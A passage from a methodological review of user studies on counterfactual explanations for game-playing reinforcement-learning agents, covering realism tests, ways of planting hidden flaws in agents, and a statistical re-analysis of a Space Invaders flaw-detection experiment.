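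Zhou and colleagues also tested how quickly people can spot a fake. Images first appear for half a second, each followed by scrambled pictures that stop the viewer from examining the afterimage. The exposure time gets shorter as the viewer keeps answering correctly and longer after a mistake, and it settles near the shortest time at which the viewer still does well. It was 439 milliseconds for StyleGAN's small faces and around the minimum of 100 for both of the two weakest generators, so the timed test could not separate those two. The untimed test could, with error rates of 10.0% and 3.8%. The timed test also took each person an hour instead of ten minutes. The untimed test is also more realistic for acceptance testing, because a customer who stops a replay to study a counterfactual state has plenty of time.

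### Choosing between two clips

Another way to avoid the inclination to answer "real" is to show a real and a generated version side by side and ask which is real. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, did this with GameNGen, a neural network that generates the shooting game Doom frame by frame as someone plays. Ten raters compared 130 pairs of short clips. They identified the real game 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% with 3.2-second clips. With 150 further pairs, taken after five to ten minutes of generated play, they were right 50% of the time. The researchers, who knew the system's weaknesses, could often pick out the real game within a few seconds. Whether images look real therefore depends on the viewer's expertise, and five minutes of Space Invaders is not enough to make someone an expert.

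For a choice between two clips, the formula is

d′ = √2 × z(share correct)

A score of 60% gives a d′ of √2 × 0.253, or about 0.36, which indicates a weak ability to tell the clips apart. A d′ of 1 would correspond to 76% correct.

Detecting such a weak ability takes many judgements. Suppose that the true rate is 60% and the researchers want an 80% chance of finding it significantly different from 50% at the two-sided 5% level. The number of independent judgements they need is

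n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194

Judgements from the same person are not independent, because some people are better than others at spotting generated images. The usual correction multiplies the required number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten judgements each and a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises from about 194 judgements to about 369, or 37 people. Thirty people making ten judgements each would therefore be too few, since they would provide only 300.

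Showing that people *cannot* tell the clips apart takes even more judgements. If they are guessing, a study needs a little over 600 independent judgements for an 80% chance of showing that their true rate is below 55%. This casts doubt on the 50% result for GameNGen, because Valevski and colleagues do not say how many raters judged each pair. If each of the 150 later pairs received a single judgement, the 95% confidence interval would run from 42% to 58%, so the raters may have been just as good at telling the clips apart as they were before.

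*NeuralOS* (Rivard, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a similar test for a network that generates a computer desktop as someone uses it. Raters watched clips, 10 to 60 seconds long, of the same actions on the real desktop and the generated one. For clips of up to 20 seconds, they told the two apart only slightly better than chance. However, the figure for free disk space kept changing on the generated desktop, which could reveal that it wasn't real. Rivard and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the bottom tenth of the picture cut off.

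Faults like this could make a side-by-side test too strict for counterfactual images. If every CSE image had one slightly blurred barrier, people who noticed it could pick the real image every time, although the blur would hardly affect what the image explains. People who use counterfactual states know the picture has been altered, so it doesn't have to deceive them. But its objects must be recognisable, and viewers must not mistake drawing errors for changes that matter to the agent. Olson and colleagues had participants rate how much of the image looked real, which comes closer to measuring this than a forced choice does. Having participants also mark the parts that looked fake would be more informative still.

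A test of realism has to include real images, whatever the task. In *ForgeWM* (2026), 41 students compared clips from three game generators and chose the best in each set for visual quality, for how well it followed the controls and for consistency over time. They made 205 choices for each criterion. Every clip was generated, so the results rank the generators but don't show how close any of them came to the real game.

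### Looking real and being possible

An image can look exactly like the game and still show something that could never happen in it. The CSE image of Seaquest with two submarines is an example, because the game only ever has one. Seaquest also allows only one of the player's torpedoes on the screen at a time. A picture with two well-drawn torpedoes would show an impossible scene, but only someone who knew the rule would notice. Conversely, some blurred images show ordinary moments of play.

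Olson and colleagues gave one reason for redrawing the whole screen: other methods make counterfactual images by copying in a patch from another picture or filling in a deleted region, and such edits easily break the rules of an Atari game. But participants rated only how real each image looked, so the ratings don't show whether they may have marked an image down because the scene was impossible or because it was poorly drawn.

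Whether a scene is possible matters because the agent learned from situations that arise in play. How it reacts to two submarines may reveal little about what it will do in actual play, where it will never meet them. Such a picture can still suggest, for instance, that the agent responds to the submarine's position, but a viewer who thinks the situation is real will draw the wrong conclusion.

A generated video can break a game's rules even when every frame looks right. If a player keeps shooting in GameNGen's version of Doom, an enemy may appear out of nowhere, because in the training data the agent usually shot when enemies were present. *StatePlay* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes generators of fighting games in which characters attack with no health left or make special moves without the full power meter these require. The researchers therefore scored how a clip looked separately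 from whether it followed the rules. They scored the look by computing how similar the clip was to footage from the real game, and had two AI models check the rules, including whether the right character won. Their own generator, which predicts health and power alongside the picture, scored 18.6% better on the rules than the best of the others.

People can also rate appearance and rules separately. In a test for *AI GameStore* (2026), a collection of games adapted for evaluating AI, 25 people played an adapted game for two minutes and then watched a clip of the original and a clip of an unrelated game. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the original at 79.7 for visual similarity and 85.6 for similar rules, and the unrelated game at 11.5 and 16.8. Much like Olson and colleagues' ablated model, the unrelated game showed that participants did not simply give everything a high score. The two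 ratings were similar for each clip because the adapted games resembled the originals in both appearance and rules.

A generated video of a robot can look real even if a robot could not carry out the movements it shows. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) tested whether 13 people could tell real robot videos from generated ones and, separately, whether a robot could carry out the movements shown. For the second test, a network inferred the robot's actions from each video, and the researchers measured how often those actions succeeded in the real world. Actions inferred from the videos of Kling, a video generator that did well on the paper's benchmark, succeeded in 9.88% of cases.

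Nearest-neighbour counterfactuals look real because they show situations that actually occurred, but they were less helpful than CSE images to participants trying to find the flawed agent.

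## Making a flawed agent for the test

To test whether explanations help people find a flawed agent, experimenters first have to make one. They need to know exactly what is wrong with it, or they can't mark participants' answers. The flaw must not show in the agent's score or in ordinary play, because participants could then find it without any explanation. It should resemble a fault that occurs in practice. It should also not be designed in a way that favours one explanation method, since that would bias a comparison between methods.

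These requirements conflict. A fault that matters in practice usually lowers the agent's score, so people can spot the flawed agent from the score alone. If the scores have to match, the agent must be able to work around the fault in ordinary play. The Pong agents that rely on the opponent's paddle have this kind of fault, which lowers their scores only when someone hides the opponent.

### Hiding parts of the screen

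Olson and colleagues trained agents that could not see some part of the Space Invaders screen. An agent that could not see half the screen played only in the other half. One that could not see the bullets spent most of the game under the barriers. Both habits make sense given what each agent could not see, but viewers would easily notice them. The researchers could not train an agent to play well without seeing the aliens, so its score would have revealed the flaw.

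Hiding the barriers, by contrast, had no effect, because the agent had learned during training where they were. An agent can therefore take account of an object it cannot see. A participant who concluded from this agent's play that it knew about the barriers would have been right about its behaviour but wrong according to the answer key.

The researchers finally hid the agent's own ship by masking the region of the screen that contains it. They do not explain how the agent plays without seeing its ship. Its shots start from the ship, so any shot visible above the mask would show roughly where the ship had been. The agent may also have memorised an opening, which would fit the researchers' report that it was nearly certain of its actions at the start and less certain later. Either would give the agent some information about where its ship is.

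The flawed agent needed 160 million game steps of training and the normal one 50 million frames, a ratio of 3.2 if steps and frames are the same unit. Their average scores ended up almost equal, although the paper does not report them.

Olson and colleagues also chose only videos in which the agent shot all the aliens before they reached the bottom and avoided every bullet. Showing both agents at their best helped to conceal the flaw. But a customer doing an acceptance test could also watch the agents lose, and might learn more from that.

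### Changing the reward or joining two agents

Huber and colleagues trained each of their Pac-Man agents with a different reward. In Pac-Man, the player eats pills in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and a "power pill" briefly turns the ghosts blue and makes them edible. One agent received the game's ordinary points, which are highest for blue ghosts. Another received positive rewards only for power pills, and the third received one point for every step it survived. Huber and colleagues consider this more natural than withholding information from an agent, and participants have to work out each agent's strategy instead of looking for an object it ignores.

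None of these agents is broken, since each pursues what its reward favours. The correct answers are also less certain than when experimenters hide an object from the agent. Huber and colleagues assume that each agent concentrates on the object its reward concerns, but an agent may learn to rely on something else, as the Pong agents did. If experimenters hide the ship, its pixels cannot affect the agent's choices.

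In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) trained three agents to play Frogger, a game in which frogs cross a busy road and then a river by jumping on logs. One agent had carefully tuned settings, and the other two had deliberate defects, one in what the agent could see and the other in its rewards. The "high-vision" agent could see cars from much further away. The "fear-water" agent received a penalty of 10,000 instead of 200 for dying in the river. Each agent then played 2,000 test games.

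| Agent | Range at which it sees cars in its own lane (pixels) | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 60 | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 140 | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 60 | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The agent did worse when it could see further, probably because it receives only one word for each direction, such as "car" or "empty". If distant cars count, "car" appears so often that the agent can't use it to tell a dangerous moment from a safe one. The fear-water agent never jumped into the river or got past the first level.

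These faults resemble real mistakes, a badly calibrated sensor and a badly chosen penalty, but the scores reveal them. That was not a problem for Sequeira and Gervasio, who wanted to know whether people could recognise an agent's strengths and limitations from short videos. The faults would be far too obvious for a test of whether people can find a flawed agent.

Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023), in *ASQ-IT*, planted a fault by joining two agents that drive a car on a simulated motorway. The first drives normally until a trigger event occurs, such as the car being in the second lane and below another car on the screen. The second agent then takes over. In one version it prefers the top lane, and in another it tries to hit other cars. It is easy to see that something is wrong when the agent steers into another car, but hard to find out what triggers this. Amitai and colleagues scored participants'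 answers about the trigger from 0 to 3, with 1 point for a partly correct trigger, 2 for naming the exact trigger among several guesses and 3 for naming it alone.

With two joined agents, the experimenters know exactly when the fault begins, but this design also favours some explanations over others. If control stays with the second agent, the same traffic scene can lead to different actions depending on whether the trigger has already occurred. A counterfactual state shows only one moment, so it could not reveal this. The ASQ-IT tool lets users choose features from menus, such as the car's lane and its position relative to other cars, and finds video clips that match, so it is well suited to finding a trigger made up of lanes and positions.

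### Taking faults from a catalogue

Experimenters who invent a flaw may choose one that is convenient but rare. They can instead use a catalogue of real faults. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compiled one for mutation testing, in which software engineers deliberately put small errors into a program to see whether their tests catch them. They analysed 2,787 items from the code-sharing site GitHub and the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, and identified 48 types of fault, including too little training, rewards that come too rarely and states that leave out crucial information. They used these to derive 15 ways to damage an agent's training, and built eight of them into their tool.

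However, the tool discards the faults a detection study needs, which are those that leave performance unchanged. It keeps a fault only if the damaged agents fail significantly more often than the sound ones, and otherwise discards it as "likely equivalent". Researchers could look for hidden flaws among the discarded faults, but they would need separate evidence that the agent is flawed, because some changes to training make no difference to what an agent learns.

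The list that Rachum and colleagues propose for their planned benchmark draws on earlier catalogues of this kind. Several of its faults concern a grid of six by six squares on which an agent collects large treasures worth 10 points and small ones worth 1. One fault gives the agent a short planning horizon by lowering the discount factor, the number by which training multiplies a reward for each step of delay, from 0.99 to 0.3. A large treasure three steps away is then worth

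10 × 0.3³ = 0.27

A small treasure one step away is worth 0.3, so the agent prefers it. With the correct setting, the large treasure would be worth about 9.70 and the small one 0.99.

Other faults on the list have a similar effect. *Reward clipping*, a common technique that caps rewards, removes the difference between large and small treasures. Another fault lowers the large reward from 10 to 1.5, and a third adds a penalty for each step that makes it worthwhile to hover near small treasures. In each case, a viewer would see the agent settle for small treasures but could not tell from this which fault was responsible. These faults are therefore good for testing whether people can diagnose a fault, but less suitable for testing whether they can detect one, because the agent collects fewer points than it should.

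Some faults involve no mistake in the code. For example, the controller of a data centre's cooling system might be trained on summer weather and then used in winter, or its temperature sensor might read 5°C too high, a fault called *sensor drift*. If the sensor is already faulty during training, the agent could learn to allow for the extra five degrees, much as the Space Invaders agent learned where the hidden barriers stood. It has no chance to do this if the fault begins after training.

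Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that their list leaves out many faults of deployed systems, including data-processing errors and differences between the software versions used in training and deployment. Bugs taken from real projects would be more realistic, but they are often hard to separate from the details of the project.

### Whether a blind agent is too easy a test

People can find the hidden-ship flaw just by noticing that one object never changes. Huber and colleagues object that an explanation may need to convey more. To understand an agent's strategy, people also have to see how an object must change before the agent acts differently, for instance whether a ghost has to move closer or further away.

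The flaw also affects the comparison between CSE and nearest-neighbour counterfactuals, because the hidden ship often moves in the retrieved images but never in those from CSE. This makes CSE's images easier to interpret and the retrieved ones misleading, so CSE's advantage might be smaller with another kind of flaw. CSE would not necessarily have an advantage over other generators. Huber and colleagues found that GANterfactual-RL also does not change the ship for the flawed agent but does for the normal one. They conclude that its images would be similarly effective for finding the flawed agent, but they did not test this with participants.

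There are still good reasons to use a blindness flaw. The catalogue by Thomas and colleagues confirms that sensors fail and that developers leave important information out of an agent's input. The answers are also easy to score, because participants choose one of four objects and nobody has to judge how accurate a written description is. Most people who saw nearest-neighbour counterfactuals failed to identify the flaw, so it was not so obvious that any picture would reveal it.

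But the comparison with a broken sensor is imperfect, because sensors often break after training. The flawed Space Invaders agent never saw its ship and trained until it could play well anyway, so it is more like a product designed without a sensor it should have had. Olson and colleagues also do not report any situation in which the agent loses points because it cannot see its ship. If it never does, a customer would have little reason to reject it. A blindness flaw is a reasonable first test, but success on it mainly shows that people can recognise when an agent ignores something, and is little evidence that they would recognise an agent that sees everything and pursues the wrong goal.

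### Checking the agents in a pilot

Experimenters can check many of these points before the main study. To match the scores, they can let both agents play many games and apply an equivalence test, as they would to compare the realism of images. Suppose that scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 200 points, and that the researchers would accept a difference of up to 50 points between the averages. If the true averages are equal, the number of games each agent must play for an 80% chance of passing the test is

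n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × (200 / 50)² ≈ 274

Comparing the agents' average scores takes little effort, because the agents can play without anyone watching. Two agents with the same average can still play in visibly different ways, so the experimenters should also compare how long the games last, how often each agent takes each action, where its ship spends its time and how it loses lives. They should then look for a changed version of the game in which the flaw lowers the agent's score, to confirm that it is a flaw.

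Next, a separate group of people should watch the videos without explanations and say which agent is flawed. They should be right about half the time. Olson and colleagues state that people could not identify their flawed agent just by watching, but their results leave some doubt. From the videos alone, 36 of the 60 participants chose the flawed agent, 19 chose the normal one and 5 could not tell. Of the 55 who named an agent, 65% were right. If they had all been guessing, a result at least this far from an even split would occur only about 3% of the time. The agents' play probably gave some hint of which one was flawed, even though nobody correctly identified what was wrong with it.

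If viewers are guessing, a pilot of this kind needs about 65 of them, each making one choice, to have an 80% chance of showing that the true success rate is below 65%. That is slightly more people than took part in Olson and colleagues' whole experiment. The pilot should also use several videos of each agent, because a flaw may not be visible in every game.

The experimenters should train several agents with each flaw and several without. Olson and colleagues used one of each, and their two agents differed in whether they could see the ship, how long they had trained, and the chance events of training, which strongly affect reinforcement learning. Even two sound agents may play so differently that viewers agree on which one looks faulty. The experimenters can test for this in the pilot study by showing people two sound agents and asking which one is faulty.

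Thomas and colleagues trained ten sound agents for each combination of game and learning algorithm, and ten damaged ones for each version of a fault. They paired each damaged agent with a sound one that had trained on the same random sequence of starting situations, so that differences within a pair were more likely to come from the fault. Ten pairs would require a lot of training in a study of CSE, which also needs a new image generator for every agent. But even three or four pairs, divided among the participants, would make the result less likely to depend on quirks in one agent's behaviour.

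## Running the flaw-detection experiment

In their second study, Olson and colleagues had 60 people look for the agent that could not see its own ship. Thirty saw CSE images and 30 saw nearest-neighbour counterfactuals, but both groups otherwise followed the same procedure.

Participants first played Space Invaders for five minutes, because people can only judge whether an agent overlooks something important if they know what a player has to watch for. Each participant then watched one video of each agent. The labels "AI one" and "AI two" did not reveal which agent was flawed.

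After the videos, participants said which agent they thought was flawed by choosing "AI one", "AI two" or "CAN'T TELL". The last option meant that people with no idea did not have to guess. Participants also guessed what the flaw was by picking one of four objects.

Participants then went through a tutorial. Many participants in the 2019 study had never come across counterfactuals, and Olson and colleagues found that guiding them through the idea in person cleared up some of the confusion. The tutorial in the second study avoided the word "counterfactual" and used a self-driving car as its example. Such an example might show a car waiting at a red light, next to the same scene with a green light, in which the car drives on. This teaches people to treat the difference between two pictures as a reason for what the car did. A tutorial based on Space Invaders could have given participants a hint,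 since an example with a missing alien might have led them to look for changes in the aliens.

Participants then studied 20 explanations, ten for each agent, in random order. This made it less likely that tiredness or practice would affect their view of one agent more than the other. They had to spend at least 30 seconds on each explanation, so nobody could click straight through, and the full set took at least ten minutes.

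Afterwards, participants saw a chart of their answers, so they did not have to remember 20 pictures and which agent each belonged to. They then answered the same questions about the two agents again. Finally, they wrote a reflection, which can reveal reasoning that a multiple-choice answer does not.

The chart may have contributed to the result. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, cite an experiment by Khanna and others in which explanations were significantly more effective in helping people assess an AI when those people also followed a structured review procedure. The experiment by Olson and colleagues tests the pictures together with the tutorial and the chart, so a customer who received only the pictures might do worse.

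### Choosing which moments to explain

A customer doing an acceptance test would choose which moments to ask about. The experiment used a rule to select these moments, called query states, so participants' results did not depend on how well they could choose them.

The rule uses the entropy of the agent's policy, which is low when the agent strongly prefers one action. With six actions, the entropy is at most log 6, or about 1.79. A policy that gives one action a probability of 0.95 and each of the others 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.28. A policy that gives one action 0.7, another 0.2 and the remaining four 0.025 each has an entropy of about 0.94.

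Olson and colleagues do not say whether they chose states with low or high entropy, but the work they took the idea from uses low entropy. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, define the critical states of a policy π as

C_π = {s | H(π(·|s)) < t}

where *H* is the entropy and *t* is a threshold that the researchers choose. Their reasoning is that people do not need to know what a robot would do in every situation. On an empty motorway, it hardly matters whether a self-driving car speeds up a little or drifts slightly to one side. If the car in front brakes hard, however, it has to slow down at once. A person who sees how the robot acts in a few such situations can make a better decision about whether to use it.

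Huang and colleagues used the game Pong to test how 72 online participants respond to errors in these states. They assembled the sets of critical states by hand, with at most one error in each. Participants trusted the agent significantly less when a set included a state in which it took the wrong action than when the set was correct. Leaving out a critical state, which would suggest that the agent did not recognise it as critical, did not significantly change their ratings. People therefore seem to notice a visible mistake more readily than something missing. In the Space Invaders experiment, participants had to notice something missing, because one agent's images never showed the ship's position changing.

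Low entropy does not always mean a moment is important. Huang and colleagues trained their agents to collect rewards while acting as randomly as possible, which encouraged them to commit to an action only when the choice mattered. An agent trained only to maximise its rewards may be nearly certain of its actions everywhere. Even with their own agents, Huang and colleagues found it more reliable to compare the future reward the agent expects from its best action with the average over all actions.

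The Space Invaders agents had learned to maximise their score, and at the start of a game the flawed one gave almost all the probability to one action in each state. A rule that favours low-entropy states could therefore choose many of its query states from the opening, even if nothing important happens there.

Spacing the query states out in time helps with this problem. In the 2019 study, Olson and colleagues excluded the two time steps after each image the rule selected. The agent chose an action every seven frames, and an Atari console shows about 60 frames a second, so two query states could be only about a third of a second apart. States that close would often show nearly the same scene. The second study used wider spacing.

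Choosing the images by a rule is better than choosing them by hand because the experimenters know the flaw and could easily, even unintentionally, favour images that make it obvious the ship has not moved. They might also choose clearer examples for their own method than for its competitor. A customer testing a new agent would have nobody to pick out the revealing images, so hand-picked ones would make the method look more useful than it is. For the 2019 images, Olson and colleagues emphasise that they ranked the game images by entropy and then applied a second rule to choose the counterfactual action.

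A rule can still select uninformative moments, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not know which query states people would learn the most from. In their Pac-Man study, Huber and colleagues instead used an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-Div, which looks for states where the agent's choice makes a large difference to its expected reward and avoids states that are too similar to one another.

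### Why participants did not predict the next action

Many studies test people's understanding of an agent by asking them to predict what it will do next. Olson and colleagues considered this test for counterfactual states in 2019 but doubted that it would work. Knowing what would change an agent's action should help people predict it, but an agent's choices can seem counter-intuitive even to people who have seen explanations.

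They based this on an experiment at their own university, described in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019). In it, 124 people without a background in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 points, the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map. Participants predicted its choice and then saw what it did. One group also saw importance maps, another saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected from each action, a third saw both, and a control group received no explanations.

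No group got better at predicting the agent as the session went on. When the agent made a surprising choice, such as attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. At four other points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, which left little room for explanations to improve predictions. Averaging over easy and hard situations can also hide the effect of an explanation that helps in only some of them.

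However, participants who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the control group when describing how the agent made decisions. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, also noticed what Anderson and colleagues describe as a type of bug. The agent predicted large penalties for harming its own side even when evaluating an attack on an enemy. This was hard to see in its behaviour because it never seemed to attack its own side unless it had no other option.

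Measuring detection makes sense for the Space Invaders experiment because an explanation can reveal a fault without making people better at predicting the agent. People could also learn to predict the flawed agent's usual moves without realising that it cannot see its ship.

Action prediction can work in other settings. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation, marked any errors they found in it and predicted the action again. Explanations from the paper's method significantly improved their predictions. The odds of a correct answer were 4 to 18 times as high as with either of two other kinds of explanation or with no explanation. Participants did about as well with these explanations as with ones written by human experts.

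The order of the steps may explain much of the difference between the two studies. In the 2025 study, people read an explanation and then predicted again. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, people predicted each decision before they got its explanation, so the explanation could only help them predict later decisions. That is harder, because people have to work out a general pattern from one situation and apply it to another.

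Counterfactual states would require this harder version. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that researchers cannot use action prediction if the explanation includes the agent's next action. Researchers usually show a counterfactual state with both the action the agent took and the action it would take in the altered scene. Participants could read off the answer for the query state, so experimenters would have to test them on new states.

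Scoring is also difficult. Koujalgi and colleagues argue that marking predictions as right or wrong discards useful information, especially when an agent has many possible actions. In their experiment with 86 participants, the agent could choose any of 36 squares in a game similar to noughts and crosses, so a random guess would be right less than 3% of the time. The researchers propose giving partial credit based on how the agent valued or ranked the predicted action. In Space Invaders, a participant who predicted the agent's second choice would score higher than one who predicted its last. Partial credit makes the measure of prediction more sensitive, but it still doesn't measure whether people can recognise a flaw.

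Researchers can also ask participants what goal an agent is pursuing. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* argues for this because agents learn to maximise their total reward over a whole game, and a single action may reveal little about that. But this question would not have distinguished the two Space Invaders agents, since both were trying to score points.

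The detection task Olson and colleagues chose closely matches the decision a customer has to make, but it also provides little data per participant. Each person gives only one answer about the agents before seeing the explanations and one after, whereas a prediction study can collect a dozen or more answers from each person.

### The results

The table shows how many of the 30 people in each group gave each answer. To identify the flaw correctly, participants had to choose both the right agent and the ship.

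| Answer | CSE, before | CSE, after | Nearest neighbour, before | Nearest neighbour, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the flawed agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Chose the normal agent or could not tell | 13 | 3 | 11 | 16 |
| Identified the flaw correctly | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

With CSE, at least ten people switched to the flawed agent, which was the right answer, and the share who identified the flaw rose from 0% to 60%. But a third of the 27 who chose the flawed agent still did not know what was wrong with it. Knowing which agent is flawed may be enough for a customer choosing between two products, but a developer repairing the agent would need to know the cause.

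Nobody identified the flaw from the videos, although about seven of the 55 people who named an agent would have been right if they had picked both the agent and the object at random. Participants probably ruled out the ship because the agent was steering it around the screen and dodging bullets, which would have made it seem obvious that the agent could see it. Participants therefore needed the explanations to correct a wrong assumption as well as provide new information, which makes the 18 correct answers with CSE more impressive.

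The number of people who found the flawed agent fell from 19 to 14 after they saw nearest-neighbour counterfactuals. The main change was that more people became unsure, with the number who could not tell rising from 2 to 7. Nine people chose the normal agent both before and after the explanations. Of those who named an agent, 68% were right before and 61% after. Five people, or 17%, identified the flaw, compared with the three or four expected if all 30 had guessed.

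### Why the real images helped less

Olson and colleagues blame the retrieved images because the flawed agent's ship sometimes moved in them, which hid the flaw, and too many irrelevant things also changed.

A moving ship is such a problem because participants had to notice a pattern across several images. A single image in which the ship stays still is weak evidence, because the ship can also stay still in the normal agent's images. Even when Huber and colleagues later generated examples in which the counterfactual action was the opposite of the original, CSE changed the normal agent's ship only some of the time.

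This is why ten explanations per agent are much more useful than one or two. Suppose that CSE changes the normal agent's ship in 40% of images, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that the images are independent. The chance that the ship stays in place in one image is 60%, but the chance that it does so in all ten is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or less than 1%. Ten images without a change would then be strong evidence that something is different about the flawed agent. If the normal agent's ship changed in only 10% of images, it would stay in place in all ten about 35% of the time, and the two agents would be much harder to tell apart. With nearest-neighbour images, the pattern breaks as soon as the search retrieves a screen on which the flawed agent's ship has moved.

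The second reason, too many irrelevant changes, fits the answers somewhat better. If the moving ship had convinced people that the flawed agent was sound, more of them should have chosen the normal agent, but that number stayed at nine. Instead, more people said they could not tell, which would make sense if they were confused. We can't be sure from the totals, because some participants may have switched to the normal agent while others switched away from it.

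Anderson and colleagues found a similar problem with too much information. At three of their 14 decision points, participants who saw both kinds of explanation predicted least accurately and the control group most accurately. Some people who saw both tried to take everything into account, while people in the control group could rely on a simple rule, such as that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. Similarly, a real Space Invaders screen with a dozen differences may give viewers more to consider than a slightly blurred CSE image with two, but help them less in deciding what matters to the agent.

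## Analysing the answers

The number of people who picked the flawed agent rose from 17 to 27 out of 30 with CSE and fell from 19 to 14 out of 30 with nearest-neighbour counterfactuals. In groups this small, changes can also happen by chance, and how unlikely that appears depends strongly on the statistical test. In Olson and colleagues' own analysis, even the fall in the second group counts as a significant success. The recalculations below use only the published totals and are not from their paper.

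### Counting the people who changed their answer

Each group's 60 answers came from only 30 people, so the answers may not all be independent. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 guide to evaluating medical AI, points out that an ordinary chi-square test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, assumes independence. For before-and-after answers, researchers can use McNemar's test. It counts only the people who changed between right and wrong, because those who were right or wrong both times provide no evidence about whether the explanations help or harm.

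If the explanations made no difference, a person who changed would be as likely to improve as to get worse. The test therefore treats the people who changed like coin tosses. If *n* people changed and *m* is the smaller of the number who improved and the number who got worse, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. If the two numbers are equal, p is 1.

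The paper does not report how many people changed in each direction, but the totals limit the possibilities. If "can't tell" counts as wrong, ten more people in the CSE group improved than got worse. Only three people were wrong afterwards, so at most three got worse, which leaves four possible cases.

| Improved | Got worse | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.006 |
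| 12 | 2 | 0.013 |
| 13 | 3 | 0.021 |

The improvement is significant at the usual 5% level in every case. In the nearest-neighbour group, five more people got worse than improved. The p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, if nobody improved, and 0.44 if all 11 people who were wrong at first improved and 16 got worse. The exact test therefore does not show that the real images made people worse at finding the flawed agent.

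A less strict version of the test may be preferable. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false alarm rates of different versions in 9,595 scenarios. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test's rate was below 4% in every scenario and usually far lower, so it misses real effects more often than necessary. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios.

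The choice between the exact p-value and the mid-p value can change whether a result is significant at the 0.05 level. In one of their examples, doctors tested 21 children for over-sensitive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed the condition and one lost it. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039.

For the CSE group, the mid-p value lies between 0.001 and 0.013. For the nearest-neighbour group, it is 0.031 if nobody improved, but 0.070 if one person improved and six got worse. So the nearest-neighbour group's fall would be significant only if none of the 11 people who were wrong at first switched to the right answer. Olson and colleagues could settle this by publishing how many people in each group were right both times, were wrong both times, improved, or got worse.

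### A significant result in the wrong direction

Olson and colleagues report that both kinds of explanation made participants significantly more successful at identifying the flawed agent (p = 0.0011 for CSE and p = 0.0009 for nearest-neighbour counterfactuals). However, accuracy fell in the nearest-neighbour group, which has the smaller p-value.

Both values can be reproduced with a chi-square test that treats the counts before the explanations as the expected counts and those afterwards as the observed ones. It keeps all three answers separate:

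χ² = Σ (after − before)² / before

In the nearest-neighbour group, the number who chose the flawed agent went from 19 to 14, the number who chose the normal agent stayed at 9, and the number who could not tell rose from 2 to 7. This gives

χ² = 25/19 + 0/9 + 25/2 ≈ 1.3 + 0 + 12.5 = 13.8

With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is just under 0.0010, or 0.0009 if truncated instead of rounded. For the CSE group, the same formula gives 13.6 and a p-value of 0.0011.

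About 90% of the total for the nearest-neighbour group comes from the rise in "can't tell". The test is significant because more people became unsure, which is not a sign of success. Squaring the differences removes their direction, so a rise from 14 to 19 and a fall from 19 to 14 can both produce a significant result. Researchers have to look at the counts to see which way the answers moved.

The formula also wrongly treats the earlier counts as if they were known exactly, although they too come from only 30 people. Before seeing the explanations, two people answered "can't tell". If four had, and 17 had chosen the flawed agent, the same answers afterwards would have given a χ² of about 2.8 and a p-value of 0.25. Statisticians usually advise against this test when an expected count is below five, because the p-value becomes unreliable.

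A chi-square test that treats both sets of counts as samples gives p = 0.17 for the nearest-neighbour group. This test still ignores that the same people answered twice, but it shows how much of the apparent certainty came from treating the earlier counts as exact.

The paper also gives p-values of 10⁻⁹ and 0.1432 for related comparisons. Reducing the answers to right and wrong and using the counts after the explanations, rather than before, as the expected ones gives similar figures. For CSE, this gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, whereas using the counts from before the explanations would give 0.0002. A sound comparison of two sets of answers should not depend on which set is used as the expected one. For the nearest-neighbour group, the same calculation gives 0.067 with the published counts but exactly 0.1432 if 18 people were right beforehand instead of 19, so either the table or the calculation may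 contain an error.

| Calculation | CSE | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| After tested against before, three answers | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| Both treated as samples, three answers | 0.014 | 0.17 |
| Before tested against after, right or wrong | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.067 |
| Exact McNemar test | 0.002 to 0.021 | 0.06 to 0.44 |

The improvement with CSE is significant in every row, so the paper's main finding does not depend on the unsuitable test. The claim that the nearest-neighbour images also helped people find the flawed agent has no support, since fewer people found it.

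### What guessing would have produced

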